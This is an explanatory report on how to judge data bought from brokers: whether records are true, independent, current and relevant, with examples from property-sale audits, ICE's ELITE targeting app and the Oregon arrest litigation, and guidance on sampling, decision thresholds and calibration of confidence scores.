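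Outlier tests flag values that are impossible or very unusual, such as a conviction dated before the person was born, or 78 new charges on one report. They can catch careless tampering and some honest mistakes. They would miss the change from 2011 to 2021, because plenty of real convictions date from 2021. They would also miss most honest errors in broker data, which look just as ordinary. Stricter tests would flag more people whose records are accurate but unusual.

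The most useful control against a dishonest insider is therefore one the broker has to run. The NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the new version. A broker could apply the same rule to individual records, require a documented reason for each change, and have a second employee approve any change that removes a debt or moves a conviction date. A buyer can ask for these controls in the contract, and for the change history of any record it questions. In the TransUnion case, an alert for edits with no documented reason might have exposed the employee before the bank made the loans.

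## Whether agreement between brokers confirms a record

A buyer who doubts a record can look it up with a second broker. Suppose a tenant-screening report lists an eviction from 2023, and another company's report gives the same eviction and the same year. The landlord may reason as follows:

1. Two brokers agree on the record.
2. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one broker does not make the same mistake by the other more likely.
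3. So the record is probably right.

The landlord can check the first premise by reading both reports, but the conclusion depends on the brokers' errors being independent. Suppose each broker gets the year wrong for 5% of evictions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%) and both will be right about 90% of the time. When they agree on a year, it is therefore wrong at most once in about 360 cases. But if the second broker copied its file from the first, they always agree, the year is wrong once in 20 cases, and the landlord learns nothing from the second report.

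Two sources are dependent if they agree because one copied the other or both drew on a third. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an example of false information spreading online. Counting the websites that repeated it would have made the false report seem well confirmed.

### How often two property brokers made the same mistake

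The property audit *Hidden Errors in Big Data* is the most direct test of whether brokers' errors are independent. Evelyn Smith and three colleagues compared ATTOM's and Cotality's data on single-family home sales in Cook County, Illinois, from 2018 to 2021 with the county's records.

They paired sales by street number, street name and year. If a sale had several possible matches, they kept the closest by full address, month and map coordinates. They dropped pairs whose addresses scored below 0.8 out of 1 for similarity or whose sale months differed by more than three.

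| | ATTOM | Cotality |
|---|---|---|
| County sales matched, out of 153,044 | 134,427 (88%) | 129,606 (85%) |
| County sales not matched (coverage errors) | 18,617 (12%) | 23,438 (15%) |
| Matched sales with a price wrong by more than 5% | 1,976 (1.5%) | 1,919 (1.5%) |
| Wrong prices on sales the other broker also got wrong | 1,512 (77%) | 1,512 (79%) |

Most coverage errors came from sales that the broker lacked or had mislabelled, for example by recording an ordinary sale as a foreclosure. Loose matching could have created false price errors by pairing two different sales, so the researchers tried stricter limits. The stricter limits removed 6,546 ATTOM matches, but only 1.7% of these had wrong prices, close to the rate for all matches, so most of the removed pairs were probably correct.

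Most of the wrong prices were simple fractions or multiples of the real price. More than half of each broker's wrong prices were about two-thirds of the real one. One broker told the researchers that it may calculate a price from the transfer tax when a county doesn't supply one. The tax is usually a fixed percentage of the price, but in Cook County, 75 municipalities set their own rates. Suppose, with invented rates, that a house sells for $300,000 in a town that charges 1%, so the tax is $3,000. A broker that applies a neighbouring town's rate of 1.5% will calculate a price of $200,000. The researchers could not confirm this explanation without the brokers' processing records, but it fits the pattern well.

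Both brokers had the wrong price for 1,512 sales, and in 99.8% of these they gave the same wrong price. The audit's figures imply that 122,083 sales matched both brokers' data. If the errors had been independent, both brokers would have been wrong on about 27 of these (1.47% × 1.48% × 122,083). Errors were concentrated in 2020, when each broker had about 3.7% of prices wrong. Allowing for this raises the expected number to about 50, but the actual number was about 30 times as large.

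A buyer who accepted only prices that both brokers agreed on would have lowered the error rate from about 1.5% to about 1.2%. If the brokers' errors had been independent, the rate would have fallen to 0.04% or less.

A majority vote among the county and the two brokers, ATTOM and Cotality, would have been worse than trusting the county alone, because the brokers would have outvoted the county whenever they shared an error. The deeds supported the county in 36 of 37 randomly chosen disagreements with ATTOM and 33 of 37 with Cotality.

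The brokers also tended to miss the same sales. The researchers could not match 11,094 county sales to either broker's records. If the two brokers' gaps had been independent, that number would have been about 2,850. ATTOM had no record of 5,615 of the 11,094 sales, and Cotality lacked 97% of those 5,615 too. An employer who finds no conviction at two brokers should therefore be careful about treating the second search as confirmation.

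Comparing summary statistics would not have exposed the problem. The median price was $270,000 in the county's data, $275,000 in ATTOM's and $280,000 in Cotality's, and most of the wrong prices were not unusual enough for an outlier test to flag.

### Why the errors overlapped

In 2014 Cotality, then called CoreLogic, bought its rival DataQuick. The FTC complained that this would eliminate one of only three companies selling national property data in bulk. CoreLogic denied that the deal threatened competition, but agreed to supply data to RealtyTrac, now called ATTOM. The FTC later alleged that the deliveries were incomplete, which CoreLogic also denied. The agency extended the arrangement until at least 2022, so it covered the whole period of the audit.

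DataQuick licensed most of its bulk data from CoreLogic before the merger, according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause and Order Modifying Order*. A customer who compared the two companies' data would often have been comparing two copies of CoreLogic's data.

Smith and her colleagues call the order the most straightforward explanation for the shared errors. It can't be the full explanation, because ATTOM was not simply reselling Cotality's file. ATTOM's data matched 12,344 county sales that Cotality's did not. The brokers may also have calculated some prices separately, using the same wrong tax rates. Shared typing errors would help to settle this. Two companies could separately arrive at two-thirds of a price, but they are unlikely to both turn $217,000 into $271,000 unless one copied the other or both copied the same document. The researchers don't report how many of the shared errors were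 typing errors.

Sources that use the same methods can make the same errors, even if none copies from another. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) describes five programs that extracted facts from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. Three used similar rules and made the same mistakes, so accepting every fact reported by at least two programs let in four false ones. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (2015) examined a far larger collection of facts extracted from the web and found that even facts with 1,000 recorded origins were right only 75% of the time. Among facts with the same number of origins, those extracted by at least eight programs were on average 70% more accurate than those extracted by only one. A buyer may therefore gain more from one source that works differently than from several that work the same way.

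### From houses to people

The property audit is only indirect evidence about records on people. A house's sale price is in a public file, while many facts in a personal profile have no official record. Regulators also rarely order one broker to supply another with data.

Data brokers often get personal data from each other, so agreement between them may not confirm a record. An FTC (2014) study examined nine brokers. According to a summary by the Center for Digital Democracy, seven of the nine provided data to each other, and the nine got most of their data from other brokers. The study is old and did not measure how often brokers shared errors. 404 Media found that credit bureaus also pass credit header data to other companies, so two companies could report the same address because both got it from a single card application.

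Overlapping sources can help brokers verify their data to some extent, according to LexBlog's account of the FTC study. This works if the sources obtained the fact separately. An address that appears in both a utility bill and a court filing has some support, but two brokers selling the same address may have got it from the same credit bureau.

Brokers that use the same methods can also make the same errors. Two background-check companies could collect court files separately and still both attribute a stranger's conviction to the same applicant, because both link records by name and birth date.

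### Detecting copying from shared errors

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for detecting copying from the mistakes that sources share. A question such as where someone works usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two accurate sources often agree on the right answer independently but seldom choose the same wrong one. Brokers that plant made-up records in their files to catch resellers rely on the same principle.

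Let ε be the chance that a source gets a value wrong, and n the number of wrong values it could give, all equally likely. Two independent sources then give:

- the same true value with probability (1−ε)²
- the same false value with probability ε²/n

If one source copies a share c of its values from the other, the probability of a shared false value rises to cε + (1−c)ε²/n, because the copier repeats the original's errors. Dividing this by ε²/n gives the factor by which one shared false value multiplies the odds that copying occurred. The table uses the settings from the researchers' test on real data (ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8).

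| What the sources report on one item | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| The same true value | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same false value | Multiplied by 400 |
| Different values | Divided by 5 |

Suppose that, before their records are compared, there is a 20% probability that one of two brokers copied from the other. The records agree on ten items and differ on two. If all ten shared values are true, the probability of copying falls to about 6%. If one of the ten is false, the probability rises to about 95%.

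A buyer needs to know which values are false to detect copying, but can't identify the false values without knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues' program starts with a guess, then alternates between estimating which values are false and estimating who copied until its answers stop changing.

In one example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only one source is right about everyone. Two others copied from a third, which is wrong about three of the five people, so a majority vote is wrong about those three as well. A program that gives copied values only a fraction of a vote corrects two of the three errors, because the source and its two copies together count as about 1.24 votes (1 + 0.2 + 0.04). Also giving more weight to sources that seem more accurate corrects the third.

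The researchers also tested the method on author lists for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookstores, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote was right for 71% of the 100. Allowing for copying between stores raised this to 83%. Also allowing for each store's accuracy and the similarity between lists raised it to 89%.

A method that considered how accurate each source was, but not whether sources copied each other, scored 79%. But in simulations where most sources were copiers, this method did worse than a simple vote, because sources that repeat one another's errors make each other look accurate. A buyer who gives extra weight to the brokers that look most reliable could make the same mistake.

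The basic method assumes that sources rarely share a false value by chance. Old addresses break this assumption, because two brokers could each have recorded the same address correctly before the person moved. The researchers extend the method to cover false values that are unusually common. The property audit needs a similar allowance, because so many of the wrong prices were two-thirds of the real price. Independent brokers that got the same sale wrong would still have given the same price about a third of the time. The brokers in the audit did so 99.8% of the time. This is strong evidence that they were not independent, but a shared tax table could explain it as well as copying could.

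Deliberate deception is harder to detect. In a simulation with 25 other sources, six sources got one false value accepted by copying only half of their values from the same ringleader and making up the rest. The basic method also uses data from only a single point in time. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes later methods that track how sources update their data and trace copying through intermediaries.

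A buyer with two brokers and no ground truth can't tell which shared values are false, so it can do little to test whether the brokers' errors are independent. But a deployer that uses verified volunteers to check for tampering can look up the same volunteers with both brokers. Suppose it checks one field for 300 volunteers and each broker has the wrong value for 2% of them. Each broker would have about six errors, and if those errors were independent, the brokers would both be wrong about only 0.12 volunteers on average. Two or three identical errors would be enough reason to stop treating the brokers as independent.

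### Finding an independent source

A second source is useful if it could be right where the broker is wrong. That source is the court file for an eviction or conviction, and the registry record for a death or house sale. The buyer has to consult the court or registry directly, because a company that resells their records may have introduced its own errors.

Official records are not fully independent of the broker, whose data may have come from them. Checking them can expose mistakes the broker made in copying, linking or calculating data, but not mistakes in the official records themselves. For example, Jesse Kipf's false death record reached many government databases, so a bank comparing several of them would have found that they all agreed.

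The person a record describes may know the facts without relying on any of these files. An applicant has a reason to deny a true eviction, so a denial alone doesn't settle the matter, but they may have a lease showing that they lived elsewhere at the time. If the applicant admits to the eviction, that is much stronger confirmation than a second broker's report, because few people would falsely admit to an eviction when they could lose a home by doing so.

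## Whether the data support the decision, tested on policing and immigration enforcement

A record can be true, belong to the right person and reach the buyer unaltered, and still not justify the decision. It is relevant if it changes the probability of whatever the decision depends on, and supports the decision only if it changes that probability enough. For example, a court-ordered eviction in 2009 is relevant to a landlord considering an applicant, but probably isn't enough to justify refusing them the flat.

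General Motors' sale of its customers' driving data is a useful example because the data could have been entirely accurate. Two brokers turned the data into risk scores for insurers and, as Gueorguieva and colleagues describe, many drivers then lost cover or paid more. Suppose the cars recorded hard braking, and 50 in every 1,000 drivers will cause a crash next year. Suppose 30% of those 50 often brake hard, compared with 20% of the other drivers. These numbers are invented.

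| | Will cause a crash | Will not | Share who will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often brake hard | 15 | 190 | 7.3% |
| Rarely brake hard | 35 | 760 | 4.4% |

Hard braking is relevant to crash risk, and an insurer could reasonably charge drivers who often brake hard more, because its profits depend on averages. But it would be a poor reason to assume that any one of them will cause a crash, since 93% will not. The record also doesn't show why the car braked. The driver may follow other cars too closely, drive through streets full of cyclists, or lend the car to a teenage son.

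Averages are much less use to a police officer, who needs grounds for suspecting the particular person.

### How a true record can fail to support a decision

Data collected for one purpose may be unsuitable for another, because a company checks its data only as far as its own purpose requires. A bank needs an address where a new card will reach the customer, so it can accept a parent's address even if the customer lives elsewhere. An immigration officer who needs to know where the customer lives could be misled by that record.

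Using data for a new purpose can also break a promise made when the data were collected. Officials in Cook County, Illinois, found that LexisNexis's products had later given ICE access to data their agencies had provided for credit checks, according to the legal technology site LawNext. This undercut the county's ordinance on ICE's requests to hold people in jail.

Government data can change purpose in the same way. *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026), a University of Michigan policy brief, reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has paid Palantir more than $113 million to combine information from sources such as the tax agency and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Agencies had kept these files separate partly so that people would trust the agencies. If patients lose that trust, some may give an old address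 or none, which would make the data worse for both the clinic and ICE.

A decision can also go wrong when somebody applies a fact about a group to one of its members. Suppose a police force buys a file that sorts neighbourhoods into types, and uses it to decide which arrested people to prosecute and which to send on a rehabilitation course. In one type of neighbourhood, police arrest 20% of these people again within two years, compared with 10% elsewhere. If the force treats all of those from that type of neighbourhood as likely to reoffend, it will be wrong about 80% of them, even if the file is accurate. Two next-door neighbours also get the same label, even if one has ten previous arrests and the other has none. The force already has their arrest histories, so it should check how much the label adds to them.

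Finally, a record can become outdated. If 10% of people move each year, about 73% of three-year-old addresses are still correct (0.9³). Among people who follow seasonal work, such as farm workers, 30% might move each year, which would leave only about 34% correct (0.7³). A buyer who tests old addresses on the general population could greatly overestimate their accuracy for farm workers.

Legal status changes too. A file may accurately record that someone applied for a visa in 2011. If that person became a citizen in 2019, the application is no longer a reason to think they are in the country unlawfully.

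### When police records train the model

Some police forces use past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, which is called predictive policing. European law bans some forecasts of who will commit crimes. Both kinds of forecast have a problem with relevance, because police know only about offences that somebody reported or officers found.

Suppose two districts have 10,000 residents each, and 500 people in each district commit an offence this year. Police patrol the first district twice as heavily as the second, and arrest 200 people in the first and 100 in the second. A model trained on these arrests will rate the first district as twice as dangerous. If the force then moves more officers to the first district, it might arrest 240 people there next year and only 60 in the second. A model retrained on the new arrests will rate the first district as four times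 as dangerous, although residents of both districts offend at the same rate.

Every arrest record in this example is accurate. The mistake is treating the number of arrests as a measure of crime, when it also depends on where officers patrolled. Unlawful arrests make the problem worse because they add people to the records who may have done nothing. More arrest data would not help, since it would come from the same patrols. The force needs a measure that is independent of its patrols, such as a survey asking residents about crimes committed against them.

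### How ELITE works

ICE has used ELITE, the Palantir app that shows possible targets on a map, since June 2025, according to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in DHS's public inventory of its AI systems. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* made the app widely known in January 2026. An extract from that report, Cox (2026), in *USA*, gives details from the user guide.

An officer can select one person on the map or draw a boundary around a neighbourhood to pull up several people at once, according to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*. ELITE displays each person's name, photograph, date of birth, full address, and the number immigration authorities have assigned them. Officers build a list of targets, supervisors approve the selections, and a team goes out to make the arrests.

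ELITE shows a confidence score out of 100 beside the address. The guide gives two examples, 98.95 and 77.25. According to the guide, the score is based on the source of the address and how recent it is. The decimal places are not evidence of precision, since a formula can produce any number of them. ELITE also shows the source, which may be the health department, the citizenship agency or "CLEAR".

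Biometric Update reports that officers use the score to decide whether to visit an address to serve an administrative arrest warrant, which an immigration official signs instead of a judge. They also use it to find areas where several promising targets live close together.

If ELITE's scores were calibrated, about 23 of every 100 addresses with a score of 77.25 would not be the target's home. The obvious way to test the scores is to compare them with what officers found at the door, but ICE does not appear to have published any such comparison.

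Even with a perfect address score, an officer would know little about the people they meet at that address. Suppose the score is 77.25 and, if the target lives there, three other adults do too. An officer who stops the first adult to leave has about a 19% chance of stopping the target (77.25% divided by four). The score may justify watching the building, but it would be very weak grounds for arresting the first person to come out.

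### What officers did with it in Oregon

The most detailed public evidence on how officers use ELITE comes from a lawsuit over arrests in Oregon. On 30 October 2025, ICE detained a woman known in court papers as M-J-M-A- in Woodburn. Immigration officers may arrest someone without a warrant only if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before they can get a warrant. M-J-M-A- and another plaintiff argue that ICE was ignoring this rule across the state, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

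Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the officers' testimony and the judge's findings. One officer compared ELITE to Google Maps and said that it plotted people with an "immigration nexus", a phrase that could cover anyone who had ever dealt with the immigration authorities, including lawful immigrants who later became citizens. People who used the app also testified that its leads were generally "not accurate". This admission is damaging, but it is only an impression and doesn't give an error rate.

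On the day of the arrests, the team went to an apartment complex based on intelligence from ICE's Portland office. One officer called the site "target rich", meaning that several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus. Officers read out licence plates to a colleague, who looked them up. They saw a man get into a white van, found that its registered owner was on a target list, and followed the van without confirming who was driving. They later said they had suspected smuggling or trafficking, but the judge called that suspicion unfounded and a pretext.

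Another officer photographed M-J-M-A- and searched for her face with Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer was not sure it was her. A second search returned somebody else. 404 Media reports that officers detained more than 30 people in the operation, which lawyers have called a dragnet.

The table compares what an officer needed to know before making a warrantless arrest with what the officers in Woodburn had.

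| What the officer needed to know | What the data offered |
|---|---|
| Where does the target live? | An address, scored for its source and age |
| Is the target in the country unlawfully? | An "immigration nexus", which a citizen could also have |
| Is this person the target? | The name of the van's owner, and two uncertain face matches |
| Is this person likely to escape before officers can get a warrant? | Nothing in the testimony suggests that ELITE addressed this |

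The van's registration may well have been correct and up to date, but it identified the owner, and the officers treated it as if it identified the driver. This account does not tie any particular arrest to a wrong address or to a record that ICE bought from a broker. It does show officers acting on leads that did not establish who was in front of them.

In February 2026 the judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, found that ICE had a pattern of arresting people in Oregon without assessing whether each person was likely to escape. He ordered it to make that assessment before any warrantless immigration arrest in the state and to document the facts of each arrest. He also warned that the underlying data could be wrong and lead agents to people who were in the country lawfully. But he based the order on the missing assessments, so more accurate addresses would not have made the arrests lawful.

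The government's lawyers argued that a January memo from ICE's acting director had already solved the problem by telling agents to make and record the assessment. The judge doubted that the memo matched what officers were doing, and the government appealed in April. Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* reports that on 2 November the judge ruled that the government had "consistently failed to follow" his order. He also found that an ICE officer had lied in an arrest report, and he questioned the truthfulness of all the arrest reports ICE had produced in Oregon, according to OPB's *‘This is sloppy work’* (2026).

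An AI system that reuses an agency's records will also reuse the false ones, so a false arrest report could do further harm. DHS lists ICE's Enforcement Integrated Database among the sources that ELITE's AI models use. If a false report is in that database, an officer in another state could take it as fact. Nobody has reported that this happened with the Oregon reports.

The testimony also suggests why officers might act on weak leads. One agent said his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. A team that has made three arrests by the afternoon has a reason to follow the van before finding out who is in it.

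### Whether CLEAR supplies the addresses

The user guide is strong evidence that something called "CLEAR" supplies addresses to ELITE. Two DHS officials believe CLEAR is the Thomson Reuters product, which is an inference, but a good one.

The history supports them. LawNext cites a 2019 article in which the law professor Sarah Lamdan used government contracts to describe an earlier agreement with ICE. Thomson Reuters supplied data, which Palantir analysed to find people to investigate, and the two systems were connected directly. A former Palantir employee told 404 Media that the older system, FALCON, used CLEAR. Both accounts are good evidence that the companies' products have worked together, but only indirect evidence about ELITE, which came later.

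Thomson Reuters (2026) responded in April that Palantir is not a customer of CLEAR and that its standard terms forbid customers to redistribute CLEAR data to third parties. The connection remains possible because ICE could be the customer and load the addresses into its own copy of ELITE, which Palantir built. Whether that would count as redistribution depends on the contract, and the government may have negotiated nonstandard terms.

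Thomson Reuters (2022) confirmed that ICE's contract for CLEAR had expired in February 2021, but this doesn't show that ICE lost access. ICE's parent department, DHS, also buys CLEAR for several of its agencies. LawNext found that DHS renewed its contract on 31 March 2026, on the ground that no other product offered the same range of data.

Reporters have sometimes overstated Thomson Reuters' role. LawNext first wrote that the company's separate $22.8 million contract with ICE included CLEAR, but corrected this after the company objected. That contract covers licence plate scans.

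It is also hard to establish what CLEAR contains. Thomson Reuters told LawNext that CLEAR holds no employment histories or insurance claims, but a contract document cited by LawNext described it as tracking changes in employment history and insurance activity. In 2022 the company confirmed that CLEAR no longer contained one kind of utility data, but a DHS document justifying the purchase lists utility data among the department's needs. The documents may date from different years or use the same words for different things. Either way, an outsider can't judge whether a record is relevant to an arrest without knowing what kind of record it is.

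### Contractors who look for people

ICE also pays private companies to find people, which debt collectors call skip tracing. Debt collectors have long used public records, databases and physical surveillance to do this. ICE sends each contractor as many as 50,000 names a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren’t solely on the streets*, which reports an analysis by the American Immigration Council, a nonprofit. The council puts the total number of people targeted at more than a million.

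Contractors search commercial and government data, increasingly with AI, to find or confirm an address. They may also take time-stamped photographs of homes and workplaces. A contractor given 50,000 names a month would have to handle more than 2,000 each working day. If it got 5% wrong, it would send ICE 2,500 wrong locations a month.

A contractor's check of an address could give false reassurance if the contractor's database got the address from the same credit bureau as CLEAR. A photograph of the house doesn't depend on the database, but it shows only that the house exists. A photograph of the target unlocking the front door would be much better evidence that the target lives there.

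The companies earn bonuses if they verify a location within one or two weeks. The council argues that this puts accuracy and due process at risk. Speed can help, since an address that takes three months to verify may be out of date by the time officers use it. But the bonus rewards quick confirmation, and the public does not know how ICE checks the companies' work or corrects their mistakes. ICE should at least count how often officers find the person at a "verified" address, and make part of the payment depend on the result.

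One contractor, BI Incorporated, has another interest in the outcome because its parent company, GEO Group, runs immigration detention centres and can earn money from holding the people BI finds.

### The case for the tools

DHS first justifies ELITE as a way to save officers time on paperwork. Officers have to find addresses in criminal histories and warrants, which are often badly laid out and hard to read. According to DHS's inventory entry, ELITE uses commercial language models to extract the addresses and put them into a standard format. Officers spend less time typing, and the department expects them to get better leads and make better-informed decisions.

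The department first presumed that ELITE was "high-impact" and then decided that it was not. The department reasons that the AI produces only tidied addresses, which are not a principal basis for any decision with significant effects on a person. It also argues that officers check each lead before acting and that enforcement decisions depend on the whole investigation.

This is a fair description of a program that copies an address out of a warrant, but a much less convincing one of ELITE as a whole. The entry leaves out the map and the confidence score, which may come from ordinary software and so fall outside an inventory of AI. An officer choosing a neighbourhood still uses the extracted addresses, the map and the score together. The argument also depends on officers checking the leads, and in Woodburn they followed a van without confirming who was driving it.

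The case for CLEAR is stronger when investigators already know whom they are looking for. In procurement documents quoted by 404 Media, DHS calls CLEAR vital to time-sensitive investigations and says its agencies could not identify targets linked to organised crime, terrorism and immigration fraud as quickly without it. Thomson Reuters gives the example of an urgent search for a missing child.

An address is relevant when police are searching for a named person. Suppose they have a judge's warrant for a man and three possible addresses. They can use a reliable score, based on each address's source and age, to decide which to try first. If he isn't there, they apologise and go to the next one. A current database may also spare the people who now live at his old address a visit. The harm from a wrong address stays fairly small as long as officers confirm who they have found before they arrest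 anyone, although a dawn raid can still frighten or injure people.

The same record is much weaker support for an arrest when officers start with a place and look for somebody there to arrest. They have no named suspect to compare people with, so they have to treat the address as grounds for suspicion. Senator Ron Wyden made this objection to 404 Media, likening ELITE to an app for finding the nearest coffee shop. His comparison fits a search that begins with a boundary drawn around a neighbourhood, but it is unfair to officers who use the app to find one person.

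### Thomson Reuters' limits on use

Thomson Reuters has worded its limits on customers' use of CLEAR in different ways. The contract language mentioned earlier forbids tracking people to deport them "solely" because of their immigration status. An internal message from a company vice president, quoted by 404 Media, is stricter and prohibits using CLEAR to find "undocumented immigrants who have not committed crimes". A company page, *Our most frequently asked questions about CLEAR*, says only that CLEAR is "not designed" for mass immigration inquiries or for deporting people without criminal records, wording that does not prohibit either use.

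The company also points out that CLEAR does not record anyone's citizenship or immigration status, so an officer cannot search it for everyone without a visa. This does little to stop ICE from finding such people, because ICE already holds immigration records and needs only the addresses. Even if CLEAR's records fit the company's description, the harm that critics fear arises when ICE combines them with its own.

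Thomson Reuters says it checks that customers have a valid legal use, monitors how they use CLEAR, and suspends or cancels access if it finds misuse. These controls could catch an officer who looks up a former partner. They may work less well if an agency moves addresses in bulk into another system. The company's logs would record that ICE received an address, but probably not that an officer later used it to choose an apartment complex.

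Critics want more than better enforcement of the terms. In their August letter, EPIC and the other groups asked Thomson Reuters to stop selling government agencies access to such data without a warrant, which bills in Congress also address. They also asked it to disclose all its government contracts for CLEAR and the categories of data each agency receives, and to publish a full assessment of the product's effects on human and civil rights. The company said in April that it had completed a human rights assessment of its products and planned to publish the main findings later in the year.

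More than 200 Thomson Reuters employees signed a letter expressing unease about the company's work for ICE and DHS and asking how it supervised the contracts. A former employee has since sued, alleging that the company fired them for raising concerns, according to 404 Media's *Thomson Reuters Fired Worker For Speaking Out About ICE, Former Employee Says*. Neither the letter nor the lawsuit proves that ICE broke the terms. To find out, someone would have to trace a sample of arrests back to the addresses that led officers there and check whether the terms allowed each use. ICE and Thomson Reuters could do this together, since ICE has the arrest files and Thomson Reuters has the search logs.

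## How much checking is enough before acting

A deployer can check bought data at two points. When a delivery arrives, it can test a sample to estimate how often records of that kind are wrong. Before it acts against someone, it can check the record behind the decision. The second check is still needed when the sample looks good, because if 99% of a million eviction records are right, 10,000 are still wrong, and the sample will have caught very few of them.

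*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, makes a similar distinction. In its example, an AI system assesses applicants from transcripts, and the transcription is worse for some applicants than for others. Someone reviewing a single case can ignore the AI's assessment and judge that applicant independently, while someone watching the whole system can switch the assessment off for everyone.

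The buyer's earlier questions lead to different work at each point:

| Question | Check on the delivery | Check on the one record |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Compare a random sample with the ground truth | Look up the court or registry file |
| Is it about this person? | Test the matching on people whose identity is certain | Compare full birth date, middle name and past addresses |
| Where did it come from? | Get a supplier list for each field | Ask for this record's source and date |
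| Did anyone alter it? | Verify the signature and compare with the last delivery | Ask for the change history |
| Does another source confirm it? | Look for errors that two brokers share | Go to the original source or the person |
| Does it support the decision? | Compare past scores with outcomes | Compare the chance of being right with a threshold |

### Auditing a delivery

To estimate an error rate, the deployer picks records at random and compares each with the ground truth. The number it needs is

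n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the error rate it expects, d is the margin it will accept, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes 1,825 records. A margin of two points takes only a quarter as many. The size of the file hardly matters, so 1,825 records are enough for a file of one million or 200 million.

A deployer that only wants to rule out a high error rate can check fewer records. Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 volunteers in a tampering check. A single error in the sample raises that limit to about 1.6%.

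A random sample may also include too few people from a minority to measure the error rate in their records accurately. Suppose 4% of records are wrong for nine-tenths of the people in a file and 14% for the other tenth. The overall rate is 5%, and a random sample of 1,825 would include only about 180 people from the smaller group, so the estimate for them could be off by five points either way. The deployer should instead draw a separate random sample from each group (stratified sampling). Estimating the smaller group's rate to within two points would take about 1,160 of its members.

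A sample drawn from the broker's file also cannot show what is missing from it. To estimate how many convictions are missing, the deployer has to take a random sample of convictions from court files and look for each one in the broker's data.

Estimating how many decisions are wrong requires a random sample, because the people who appeal or complain may not be typical. During the pandemic, California disqualified 3.4 million unemployment claims because applicants had not supplied requested information, mostly identity documents. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned 78% of those decisions, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). The other 3.2 million may have had weaker cases or may have given up. The office, which advises the state legislature, proposed that judges and the State Auditor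 review a random sample of denials to find out how many were improper.

### How small errors add up

A decision often uses several fields about one person. If each of ten fields is right for 98% of people, and the errors are independent, all ten are right for 82% of people (0.98¹⁰). For all ten to be right for 99% of people, each field would have to be right for about 99.9%.

If errors tend to occur in the same people's files, for example because a broker merged two people's records, more than 82% of files will have no errors. The deployer can measure the share directly by checking all ten fields for each person in the sample and counting the people with at least one error.

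Checking matters most when a single wrong field can trigger a flag. A system that rejects applicants for an eviction, a conviction, a bankruptcy or an address mismatch gives each applicant four chances to be rejected by mistake.

### How sure to be before acting

Let p be the probability that the grounds for acting are right. Let W be the cost of acting wrongly, and O the cost of wrongly failing to act. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × W and holding back costs p × O. Acting is the cheaper choice only if

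p > W / (W + O)

Suppose an advertiser loses one cent by showing an advertisement to the wrong person, and four cents of expected profit by not showing it to the right one. Showing the advertisement is then worthwhile if the chance that the person is the right one is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The label "aged 35–44" would be good enough, even though it was right only 32% of the time in the tests of cookie data.

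Suppose a police force considers one wrongful arrest as bad as leaving 20 wanted people free for another day. The threshold for an arrest is then 20/(20 + 1), or about 95%. That probability has to cover everything the arrest depends on. If officers are 95% sure of each of three things, that the warrant is still valid, that they have the right building and that the man at the door is the suspect, they are only about 86% sure overall. An address score like the ones in ELITE covers only part of what the arrest depends on.

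The numbers for an arrest are a matter of judgment, and the law may forbid an arrest whatever the result of the formula. The formula is still useful because deployers must state how bad they think each mistake would be in order to use it. It also shows how self-interest can distort the answer. The advertiser bears the losses from both of its mistakes, but a landlord who wrongly refuses an applicant loses little, while the applicant may lose a home. A landlord who counts only their own losses will set the threshold far too low.

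A report that passes the threshold may still be worth checking. In the earlier example, 25% of the convictions reported to an employer are wrong. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the applicant $4,000 and a wrongful hire costs the employer $6,000. The threshold is then 40%, so a report that is right 75% of the time passes easily. But each refusal still carries an expected loss of $1,000 (25% of $4,000), and looking up the court file might cost $20, so the employer should look it up. An advertiser has less than a cent at stake on each advertisement, so no check on an individual is worth paying for.

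### Testing a confidence score

A deployer can put a vendor's score into this formula only if the score is calibrated, so that records scored 80 are right about 80% of the time. Suppose a debt collector buys addresses with scores and sends someone to 400 addresses, picked at random, in each of three bands:

| Average score | Addresses visited | Debtor lived there | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
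| 95 | 400 | 352 | 88% |
| 80 | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| 60 | 400 | 208 | 52% |

The scores rank the addresses correctly but are too high in every band. Chance could explain a gap of about five points at most, not the 15-point shortfall in the middle band. The collector can keep using the scores if it treats a score of 80 as 65%, and it should repeat the test when the broker changes its sources or formula.

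The collector has to visit some low-scoring addresses that it would normally ignore, or it will never learn how often they are right. It should also test groups separately, since a score can be calibrated overall but too high for people who move often. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If 70% of addresses are right, a broker could give every address a score of 70 and be perfectly calibrated, but the collector could not tell which ones to doubt.

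The outcome also has to be independent of the score. If a fraud team closes every flagged account and counts each closure as a confirmed fraud, every flag will appear correct.

### California's frozen unemployment claims

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, hired a fraud consultant to review nearly 10 million claims. The Legislative Analyst's Office does not name the consultant, but EDD told the California State Auditor that it had contracted with Thomson Reuters that month to review its data. The software came from Pondera, which Thomson Reuters had bought in March 2020. It also drew on CLEAR, the database that ICE uses.

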